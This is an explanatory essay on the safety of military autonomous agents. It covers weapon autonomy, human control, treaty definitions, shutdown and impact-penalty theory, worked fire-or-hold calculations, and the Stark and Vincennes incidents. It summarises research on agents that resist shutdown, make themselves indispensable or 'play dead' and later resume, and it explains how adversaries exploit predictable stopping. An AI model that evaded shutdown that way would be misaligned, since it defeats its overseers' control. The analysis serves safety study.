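# Safety of autonomous agents in military operations where every action carries risk

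## What military autonomous agents do and where humans decide

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Armed forces use such agents to shoot down incoming missiles, hunt enemy radars, steer drones through jamming, defend computer networks and, more recently, help staff officers plan operations. Some are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A warehouse robot usually has a risk-free default, an action such as stopping or doing nothing that is always available and harms nobody, but a weapon that guards people under attack often has none.

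Suppose a warship's defence system is tracking an unidentified aircraft 30 kilometres away. The aircraft is flying straight at the ship at 250 metres a second and has not answered the radio. If the ship has to fire before the aircraft comes within 10 kilometres, the crew have a time budget of 80 seconds, which is the time left to decide before one of the options disappears. Firing may bring down an airliner with a broken radio, while holding fire may let a bomber release its weapons and kill sailors. The system can also hand the decision to an officer, which is called deferral. The officer may know something the radar cannot show, such as a flight plan. But the aircraft covers a kilometre every four seconds while the officer thinks, and the ship holds fire until the officer answers.

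Shooting down the airliner would be a wrong engagement, which means using force against someone or something that should not have been attacked. If the crew let the bomber through, that would be a wrong hold, a failure to use force against a real attacker who then does harm. With the same radar and 80 seconds, a crew that demands more certainty before firing will commit fewer wrong engagements but more wrong holds. Better sensors or more time can reduce both. Some risk, called residual risk, remains even after all the chosen safety measures are in place.

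### The kinds of agent in use

Air and missile defence is the oldest case. Navies have carried radar-guided guns like the American Phalanx since the 1970s. The Phalanx can select and fire at incoming missiles using criteria set by its operators. A missile flying just above the sea leaves the crew too little time to approve each shot, so they put the gun in automatic mode and monitor it.

A loitering munition circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by striking it. The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, attacks air-defence radars, and a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the weapon searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. Enemark's written evidence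 to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, adds that the Harpy can operate only for a set time and within a set area. These are preset limits, which people fix before launch to restrict the area, duration, target type and number of engagements.

Some drones guide themselves in the last seconds of flight because enemies jam their radio links. Most drones need a continuous link to a pilot and go off course when they lose it. With guidance software, the pilot marks a target in the video, and the drone tracks it and steers into it without the link. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. A drone whose target was marked by a person is not an autonomous weapon system in the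 sense given above, unless its software may pick a different vehicle after the link drops.

Cyber-defence agents read logs and network traffic, and when they detect what looks like an intrusion, they may close a connection, lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network. A NATO research group has published a reference design, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defence Agent, for software that would run aboard military equipment and fight malware when no specialist is within reach. It is not a fielded product. Isolating a healthy server may blind the air-defence crew who depend on it, while leaving an infected server running gives the intruder more time.

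Language-model agents, which use the kind of model behind chatbots, work on documents and plans. In 2025, the US Defense Innovation Unit started one such project, Thunderforge, to help the staffs of regional commands draft and compare courses of action. Although these agents don't fire weapons, they can contribute to a mistaken attack if a staff adopts a target list that contains an error.

### One engagement, step by step

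Armed forces handle targets that appear at short notice in seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The ship needs only five: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Detection is automated on any modern warship. Radar picks up echoes, and software joins successive ones into a track that shows the object's speed, height and heading.

Identification is the first step that people and machines share, though they do their parts at different times. The system compares the track with stored profiles and checks whether the aircraft's transponder gives a friendly or civilian reply. People build those profiles beforehand, choose which categories count as hostile, and set how close a match has to be. Sari argues in the Lieber Institute post that this advance work settles only the category. People can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets,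 but someone or something must still determine whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. When a weapon selects its own target, the machine has to do this after launch. The machine's share of the work can be larger than it is with the Harpy. Rafael's SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, learns the visual characteristics of a target type before the strike and matches what its camera sees against them, so it uses shape and appearance as a proxy for whether the object is a legitimate target under the law.

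Deciding whether to attack a particular object now is a separate step only if someone has made it one. In a manual mode, an officer considers the match, whatever else is flying nearby and the time available, then approves or rejects the attack. In a Harpy, a match above the threshold triggers the dive, so the only human decision is to launch it with those settings. Saying "the machine decides" obscures the fact that the weapon compares signals in flight, while people judged hours or months earlier which results would justify an attack.

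Firing can still go wrong after a sound decision because the situation can change. The agent therefore needs a fallback for when it can neither continue as planned nor get an answer. The Harpy, for example, breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This rule is sensible for an attacking weapon, but for the ship with the unknown aircraft approaching, both options mean holding fire, at least for a while.

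The last step is assessment, which means checking whether the shot hit and whether anything else is coming. A defensive gun in automatic mode has to do this within a second or so, because the result determines whether it keeps firing or turns to the next missile. After a planned strike, analysts may take days.

### Where the human stands

Human control of a weapon is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement; with a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it; and with a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Much of the practical difference between "in" and "on" is whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. The same gun can be switched between these modes. Supervision also depends on having enough time to intervene. An officer who has three seconds to veto a shot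 but needs five to read the screen is effectively out of the loop.

A system can refer a decision to an officer who then defers to the system's recommendation, all within ten seconds. This can happen when the system refers a decision because its confidence is low, and the officer, who has no other information, approves the best guess shown on the screen. The officer has formally made the decision, but has based it only on the system's guess. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it or despite other evidence, makes this more likely. Enemark points out that it can also happen without complacency, when events move too fast for operators to follow and they feel they have no choice but to trust the output. Enemark calls this trust "forced and therefore false".

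A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department attaches no number or minimum to this phrase and enforces it by procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The ship's gun falls under this exemption. The policy allows autonomy most easily where there is the least time to act, which is also where a supervisor can do least. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

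The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", has no agreed definition either. It is a test of whether anyone could in fact have used the judgement that the American phrase obliges designers to leave room for. Enemark offers five signs of such control: people control the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets; they can exercise that control in time; they do not trust the AI too much; someone can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing; and the control is part of the system's design, so that nobody can easily give it away. The Harpy does badly on these criteria despite its preset limits, because apparently nothing in its design makes it break off if people come near the radar it is diving on.

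### Why states disagree about the definition

States have argued since 2014 about what an autonomous weapon is, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use a broad definition, under which an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets by itself after activation. The Harpy already meets this definition. Around 2023, when Enemark was writing, the British government reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without human oversight. Because hardly any system meets that definition, the Ministry of Defence could say that it neither operated lethal autonomous weapons nor planned to develop them.

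Much of the diplomacy has been about whether the definition should include the verb "identify". The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts dropped it from the draft definition in May 2025, but the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored it that December, so that a system had to "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. Requiring a machine to do all three makes the definition easier to avoid, because a government can point to some small human contribution to identification and declare that its weapon falls outside it. Sari would drop the word for a related reason: people and machines each do part of the identifying in every real system, so no weapon performs the whole function alone. The ICRC (2026) instead defended the draft as it stood and warned states against any narrowing.

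The Group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026 that included the word "identify". Shortly before, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Under this reading, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation for it to strike. It falls inside if they have named only a class of targets and the system finds its own within that class. The radars that the Harpy attacks are such a class. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct control in every phase of use, which would readily allow a weapon that runs on preset limits.

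Targeting software is also hard to classify. Under the Geneva definition, a program that recommends targets to a person is a decision-support tool, not a weapon. CSIS argues that this definition is too narrow because the choice to strike increasingly happens in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets. It would count any agent that can select and engage targets, whether the agent sits in a munition or commands one. The argument is strong for software that can launch a weapon. It is weaker for a planning agent whose output a staff officer still reads, though how much weaker depends on how closely the officer reads it.

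A definition of autonomous weapons determines what a future treaty could restrict, so states that already own or want them have reason to keep it narrow. At a September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, while Austria's complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument whose legal force is still undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

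### Deployment in late 2026

People still make most of the firing decisions. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but a single small attack drone typically occupies three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to strike. The extent of the exceptions is hard to establish. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, with its V2U drone as the nearest case. These statements can hardly both be right unless "fully" is meant loosely. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a November Associated Press story, say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some select instances but not widely rolled out. In the United States, the Maven Smart System, software for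 intelligence and targeting, became a formal programme in March 2026, and Pentagon officials announced a network of AI agents for commanders that June. A Pentagon official said then that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but revised targeting doctrine from April, described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced the command in October.

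## Why combat leaves no risk-free action

A driverless car that loses a sensor can pull over, and a factory robot can stop mid-motion, so both have a default action that is risk-free or close to it. Engineers call the car's version a minimal risk condition. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a car usually reaches it by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a car that moves less is less likely to hit anything.

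Even on the road, stopping is not always safe. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets, as Tandon and colleagues recount. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats a stop in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and a stop on the hard shoulder as usually the least risky choice. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because the least risky stop available may still carry more risk than people accept. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two months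 earlier, SAE, an engineering standards body, had pointed out in a comment on the draft (*ADS*, 2026) that the text required no report when a car reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place.

In these cases the stopped car got in somebody's way, but other drivers usually brake and steer around a stopped car. In combat, a vehicle that stops becomes easier to hit, and a ship that holds fire does not slow the aircraft flying at it.

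### Where safety theory assumes a harmless stop

Much theoretical work on controlling AI systems assumes an equivalent of the hard shoulder. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what an agent must do so that a person who can shut it down is safe. They measure outcomes by the person's utility U, with zero as the neutral level, and set three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
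- Vigilance: the person does ask whenever, given what they know, shutdown would be better than letting the agent carry on.
- Caution: shutdown does not leave the person below neutral in expectation, or E[U | shutdown] ≥ 0.

Under these conditions, the person's expected utility is provably at least zero. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutdown, the person asks the agent to shut down and it does, so the agent never does worse than shutdown would. Caution ensures that shutdown itself has an expected utility of at least zero.

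Without the caution condition, the proof guarantees only that an obedient system and an alert officer will do no worse than shutdown. For the warship with the unidentified aircraft, shutdown means holding fire, and if the aircraft is a bomber, sailors die. Carey and Everitt added the condition to stop an agent from making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off. A ship's defence system becomes indispensable when the ship is attacked, even if the system did nothing to bring that about.

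Carey and Everitt point out that anyone can shift a utility function so that zero stands for whatever level they require. Setting zero at the expected result of holding fire might rescue the theorem, since caution would then hold automatically, but a "beneficial" agent would only have to do no worse than holding fire. Their algorithm, which maximises the agent's reward subject to the three conditions, needs at least one policy that meets all of them, and with a bomber inbound there may be none. They concede that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and say that shutdown should ideally return control to the user responsibly. On the ship, that would leave the officer with the same two options and less time. The off-switch game, a simpler model of when a machine should let a person turn it off, also gives being off a value of zero.

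*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) treats stopping as harmless by definition, modelling shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The paper examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different setting. Suppose that every near-optimal agent reaches a safe state within N steps on average. The paper proves that in a similar enough setting, agents somewhat closer to optimal still reach one within N + 1 steps, provided that no other state closely resembles a safe one. This condition rules out agents that "play dead" and later resume.

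Gunter and colleagues say that their framework allows safe states to be limited to harmless shutdowns. This is a reasonable choice for studying whether agents resist shutdown, and they warn that an agent that eventually stops may still do harm first. But the definition doesn't help when no harmless state exists. The ship also can't enter and stay in a state of holding fire, because the aircraft keeps coming closer.

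### The do-nothing baseline

Other researchers try to stop an agent from causing damage on the way to its goal by penalising it for changing the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general scheme as

R = R_spec − λ · d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the distance between the two, and λ sets how heavily the distance counts. Everything then depends on the baseline.

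Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three candidate baselines for measuring an agent's impact. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to reverse its own earlier work, even when doing so causes harm. The third baseline, the world as it will be if the agent does nothing from now on, avoids both problems but requires a do-nothing action, which Naiff and Goel write as ∅.

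A self-driving car about to enter a curve will crash if it does nothing, so inaction isn't always a safe default. Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a car on a highway. They accept that inaction is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but not for a machine that has to keep steering. Even a baseline in which the agent never acted fails if the agent took over the wheel from a person while the car was moving. Experts could write a safe default by hand for a particular task, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues call the general problem open. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, warns that a step-by-step inaction baseline may predispose agents to inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

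Suppose the aircraft really is a bomber, and the penalty depends only on whether the ship stays afloat and whether the aircraft keeps flying, each scored 1 or 0. If the system holds fire, the ship sinks and the aircraft survives. That outcome is also the baseline, so the penalty is zero. If the system fires, the ship survives and the aircraft does not. Attainable utility preservation, one measure of this penalty, counts gains and losses alike, so both scores differ from the baseline and the average deviation is 1, the maximum. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it gives a penalty of 0.5 for the aircraft and no credit for the ship. Both measures therefore give firing a higher penalty than holding fire, even though firing saves the ship.

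A large enough task reward for the ship's survival would outweigh the penalty. But the ship's protection would then depend on the reward, and designers would again have to state exactly what they value, which the baseline was meant to spare them. Lindner and colleagues mention "discharging onboard weaponry" as an atypical action, one that a penalty can discourage without much disturbing an agent's normal work, but firing is the normal work of a defensive gun.

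### Safe against every enemy move

Control theory offers an exact test of whether a safe course of action exists. Let x be the state of the system, u the agent's action and d a disturbance that the agent does not control. The next state is f(x, u, d). Some states count as failures, such as a collision or a hit on the ship. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, define the maximal robust safe set as

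Ω* = {x : some strategy for u keeps the system out of failure, at every future time, against every strategy for d}

The agent has a strategy that guarantees safety against every disturbance d the model allows if and only if its state is inside Ω*. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) uses the older name for this set, the viability kernel, and notes that if it is empty, no strategy can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance from any starting point.

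Engineers find the set by treating the problem as a game, which *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes as zero-sum: the controller tries to keep the system within its limits while the disturbance tries to drive it out. Let g(x) be the margin of safety in a state, negative if the state is a failure. The value of a state is then

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

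For each action the agent might take, the inner minimum gives the result of the disturbance's most damaging response. The maximum then selects the action whose worst response does the least damage. The order of these two operations matters because the disturbance can react to each of the agent's actions. The outer minimum is included because a single failure along the way counts, however well things go afterwards. The robust safe set contains the states where V is zero or more.

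For most robots, the disturbance d is wind, friction or an error in the model. None of these is chosen to harm the robot, so assuming the worst case is more cautious than realistic, though it can still be useful. In 50 simulated trials, Oh and colleagues had a trained adversary disturb a four-legged robot as it walked. The robot stayed safe in every trial with their safety filter and in 16 percent of trials without it. In combat, d includes the moves of people who are looking for the most harmful response to the agent's actions, so the worst case fairly describes what the agent faces.

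The geometry of an interception shows how an enemy can leave a defender outside the set. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the boundary for an interceptor guarding a straight line against a slower attacker. When the interceptor starts on the line, the boundary is the attacker's distance from the line divided by its distance from the interceptor. If the attacker's speed, as a fraction of the interceptor's, is above that ratio, the attacker gets through whatever the interceptor does.

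Suppose a drone is 6 kilometres from the line, and the interceptor waits on the line, 8 kilometres from the point nearest the drone. They are 10 kilometres apart, so the ratio of the drone's distance from the line to its distance from the interceptor is 0.6. The drone's best course slants away from the interceptor, towards a point on the line 4.5 kilometres beyond the nearest one. The drone has to fly 7.5 kilometres to get there and the interceptor 12.5, which is again a ratio of 0.6. An interceptor that flies at 100 metres a second can always catch a drone that flies at 50. If the drone can fly at 70, the interceptor could still lose even if its software made the best choice at every moment.

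Delay shrinks the safe set, the range of situations from which a system can still guarantee safety. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) treats late information for the defender as a head start for the attacker. In the example, the drone flying at 50 metres a second gets through if the interceptor leaves about 24 seconds late. A system that waits half a minute for an officer's approval therefore loses a guarantee it had when it requested that approval.

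A warship outside its robust safe set may still survive, because the suspected enemy may miss, turn back or turn out not to be hostile. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses a stronger idea, the inevitable collision state, in which an aircraft is so deep in a valley that every path it can fly ends in the ground. Being inside the robust safe set guarantees safety only against the disturbances in the model. If the model relies on an intelligence estimate that a drone's top speed is 50 metres a second, and the drone can reach 70, the guarantee is invalid.

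### Where the risk comes from

Doing nothing is also an action, and the enemy can plan for it as for any other. The risk of doing nothing depends on what the agent is guarding and whether anyone is attacking at that moment. Stopping predictably makes a car safer because other drivers can adapt to it, but in combat the enemy can exploit it. If an enemy learns that an agent stops whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can stop the agent by making them disagree.

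Deception can create a bad choice out of a position that the defender could otherwise handle. Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, a study with co-authors from the US Air Force and Army research laboratories, analyse a turret that must turn to face two attackers before they reach a circle around it. Both attackers are slow or both are fast, and the turret's controller does not know which. From some starting positions, the number of attackers who get through depends on which one the turret turns to first:

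| Turret's choice | Attackers are slow | Attackers are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Try to stop both | 0 get through | 2 get through |
| Make sure of one | 1 gets through | 1 gets through |

The turret's controller can watch how the attackers move, and a single burst of speed would show that they are fast. Fast attackers therefore fly slowly, on exactly the course slow ones would take, so the controller cannot tell which kind it faces. Shishika and colleagues derive the starting positions from which attackers can force the turret to guess. Flying slowly loses ground, so the deception helps the attackers only from some positions. The researchers leave the choice of gamble to the particular application.

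Wu and colleagues extend the idea to a defender that moves and to attackers whose top speeds differ. They find that attackers who hide their speed can sometimes do better than they would if everyone knew it, and their numerical plots suggest that the positions where this happens are common. Both results come from mathematical models that treat attackers and defenders as points on a plane and assume everyone can see every position perfectly. The results show that rational attackers can gain by hiding what they can do, but not how often real attackers manage it. The models also leave out the false radar returns and missing tracks that real defenders have to deal with.

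A ship can be unsure of an aircraft's identity even when no one is trying to deceive it. In the ship example, the airliner's radio is broken. At the last moment, the ship has two possible actions and the aircraft has two possible identities. Each identity has a different safe action, and warship crews have chosen the wrong one in both cases. No single action is safe for both identities, but the definition of the robust safe set requires one strategy that works in every case.

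A strategy can include gathering more information, though. With ten minutes left, the crew might call on other frequencies, check a flight plan or send a fighter to look. If one of these checks would always distinguish an airliner from a bomber before the deadline, the ship may still have a safe strategy. It loses that strategy when too little time remains for the check, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed.

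A wrong engagement is also irreversible. A warehouse robot can move a misplaced box back, but a crew cannot undo a missile hit. This is a good reason to wait while time remains, because a crew that holds fire can still fire later. The argument weakens as the deadline approaches. At the deadline, holding fire becomes just as irreversible as firing, so preferring the reversible action no longer helps the crew choose. Warning shots, jamming or a change of course are less final than a missile, but they use up part of the same 80 seconds and may not work.

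Third parties can face danger whatever the agent chooses. If an interceptor hits an attack drone over a city, wreckage falls on the streets below. If the defenders let the drone pass, its warhead lands somewhere else, perhaps on other civilians. The defenders can influence who is in danger, and often how many, but they cannot reduce the number to zero. An enemy who knows that defenders hesitate over a city has a reason to route drones across it. The robotaxi in Austin created a milder form of this problem when it lowered its own risk of a collision but raised the risk for people waiting for medical help. A cyber-defence agent that disconnects a port's computers to contain malware may protect a naval base while stopping civilian cargo.

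### What firing and holding fire cost

When no action is safe for every possible identity of a contact, a commander has to compare the risks numerically. Suppose the system's evidence gives a probability p = 0.6 that the contact is an attacker. Let the harm from firing on a contact that is not an attacker be A = 100, and the harm from holding fire against an attacker be B = 40, in whatever unit the commander uses. A correct decision counts as zero harm. These invented figures make wrongly firing the worse mistake, as it would be if the contact might be a full airliner and the ship had some chance of surviving an attack.

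| Action | If the contact is an attacker (0.6) | If it is not (0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Hold fire | 40 | 0 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |

Holding fire is better here, even though the contact is more likely than not to be an attacker. Firing becomes the better choice when its expected cost falls below that of holding:

(1 − p) × A < p × B, which gives p > A / (A + B) = 100 / 140 ≈ 0.71

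At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 10 for firing and 36 for holding. At the threshold, both options have an expected loss of about 28.6, the highest the better option ever reaches. The hardest case for this crew is therefore a contact that is 71 percent likely to be hostile. The better option has no expected loss only when the contact's identity is certain (p = 0 or p = 1).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to B. If the ship carries many more people and the loss from a wrong hold is 400, the threshold drops to 0.2. At p = 0.6 the crew should then fire, because the expected loss is 40 if they fire and 240 if they hold. No sensor can measure A or B, because they express how much one set of deaths counts against another.

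Worst-case reasoning is excellent for showing that a guarantee exists, but it is a poor guide when none exists, because it ignores everything the crew knows about which case is likely. A designer who wanted to avoid probabilities could choose the action with the least bad worst case, as in the game against d. With the original numbers, that rule always means holding fire, since the worst-case loss is 40 for holding and 100 for firing. This is true even at p = 0.99, where the expected loss is 39.6 for holding and 1 for firing.

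The expected-cost rule can pick the wrong action if p is inaccurate. If contacts that the system scores at 0.6 turn out to be attackers 80 percent of the time, the true expected cost is 32 for holding fire and 20 for firing, so a crew that follows the rule correctly will wrongly hold fire. An enemy can also cause this error deliberately. Attackers who know the threshold have a strong incentive to fly like airliners until their score falls below 0.71, and the defence will let through those that succeed even though it is working as designed.

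### Where waiting is cheap

This argument does not cover everything that armed forces do with autonomous agents. A robot truck on its way to a rear depot can stop for an hour, usually with no consequence beyond the delay. A planned strike on a bridge or a fuel store can often wait for the next day's photographs, because the target will not move. In the example, such cases correspond to a small B. If wrongly holding fire causes a loss of 1 instead of 40, the threshold rises to 0.99, and at p = 0.6 the expected loss is 0.6 from holding and 40 from firing. Holding is then close enough to a risk-free default for most purposes, and theories that assume stopping is harmless become useful again.

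Waiting carries little risk only until circumstances change. A decision about the bridge can wait until the day an enemy column is due to cross it, and the truck can stop safely until it reaches a stretch of road that enemy drones are watching.

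## Incidents in which firing and holding fire both killed

Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987, the USS Stark held fire against an attacking aircraft and lost 37 sailors. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes fired on an airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Patriot, a land-based American air-defence system, has also made both kinds of mistake. In 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 Americans, and in the 2003 Iraq war, batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

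### The Stark

In May 1987, Iraq was attacking ships that traded with Iran. It was not at war with the United States, and American crews were used to seeing Iraqi fighters pass. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage flew south down the Gulf. The crew of an American radar plane warned the USS Stark about it at 20:00, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The copy of the 1987 investigation report released by the U.S. Navy (2018) describes what followed almost minute by minute.

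At about 20:15, the captain told the officer in charge of the combat centre to watch the Mirage closely. The ship's own radar tracked it continuously from 21:01. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles (80 kilometres) away, an operator asked to radio the standard warning, and the officer answered "No, wait". At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles, inside the range of the Exocet missiles it was known to carry. Nobody in the combat centre noticed the turn for about two minutes, and by then the pilot was launching his first missile. The crew sent their first warning at 21:08. The first Exocet hit at 21:09 and the second less than 30 seconds later.

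The crew thus had about two minutes between the Mirage's turn and the first launch, and about four before the first hit. The ship's close-in gun stayed in stand-by, and the Stark never fired a weapon. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50, the weapons control officer's seat was empty, and the captain was in his cabin. Nobody decided to hold fire; the officer on watch assumed that the Mirage would fly past, and by default a system left in stand-by does not fire.

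The rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves. In them, the Navy told captains that it did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that the investigators concluded the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. It is less certain whether switching the gun to automatic would have been enough, because the gun had an intermittent fault, the crew had not test-fired it since March, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear shot. The captain and the weapons officer resigned from the Navy, which revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf.

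### The Vincennes

The Vincennes had Aegis, a radar and command system then new to combat. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military jets. Fogarty's (1988) *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. The Airbus was 27 minutes late. It climbed steadily inside a civilian air corridor 20 nautical miles wide, and its transponder sent a civilian code throughout.

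Early in the flight, an operator using a separate console saw a different code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That console did not follow a moving target unless the operator adjusted its range by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator announced a possible F-14, a colleague put the label on the large shared screen, and from then on most of the team treated the aircraft as a fighter. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

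Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The Airbus covered the next ten miles in about a minute and a half, during which several of the crew came to believe it was diving at them.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What some of the crew later recalled |
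|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | about 10,000 feet | decreasing |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The large screen could not show altitude. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed on the reports of a dive without checking the console. An operator pressed the button that authorised firing and Rogers turned a key, so Aegis did not fire by itself. Two missiles hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship.

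The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the ship would have kept treating the aircraft as hostile because it was unidentified and ignored warnings. This view is slightly inconsistent with Crowe's recommendation that the large screen should show whether a contact is climbing or descending.

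Crew members on the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged from the airliner's altitude and civilian transponder signal that it was a civilian flight. Their captain considered it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

Besides the screen, Crowe backed a stronger air-warfare post in the combat centre, and Crist proposed research into how stress affects crews. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist had issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

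### Whether the Stark's lesson led to the airliner's loss

The documents give some support to the view that the second disaster resulted from efforts to avoid repeating the first. Crowe wrote that after the Stark, commanders received revised rules that clarified their authority to act once an aircraft showed hostile intent. The revision stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. Fogarty listed the thought of the Stark among the human factors that affected the decision.

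Fogarty did not find that Rogers would have held fire under the old rules. Those rules already made captains responsible for defending their ships against an imminent attack, so the revision seems to have changed the emphasis more than what captains were allowed to do. The ship was also in a gunfight and had received intelligence warnings about that weekend, and an aircraft labelled as a fighter was flying straight at it. Any of these could have led a captain to fire even if the Stark had never been hit.

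The memory of 37 dead sailors could plausibly have lowered the threshold for firing by making wrongly holding fire seem worse. The crews' routine may have had the same effect. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. A crew with this experience might well expect any aircraft it challenged to be military. That inference goes beyond what Fogarty wrote.

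The Stark's radar was tracking the Mirage when it turned, and the Vincennes' radar was tracking the Airbus as it climbed. In both combat centres, a display showed information that should have changed people's minds, but the right person did not read it in time. These were the crews' most serious failures, and they had little to do with how readily the rules let them fire. Better displays and disciplined checking could have reduced the risk of both disasters, whereas the new rules of engagement could help with only one.

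### The Patriot at Dhahran

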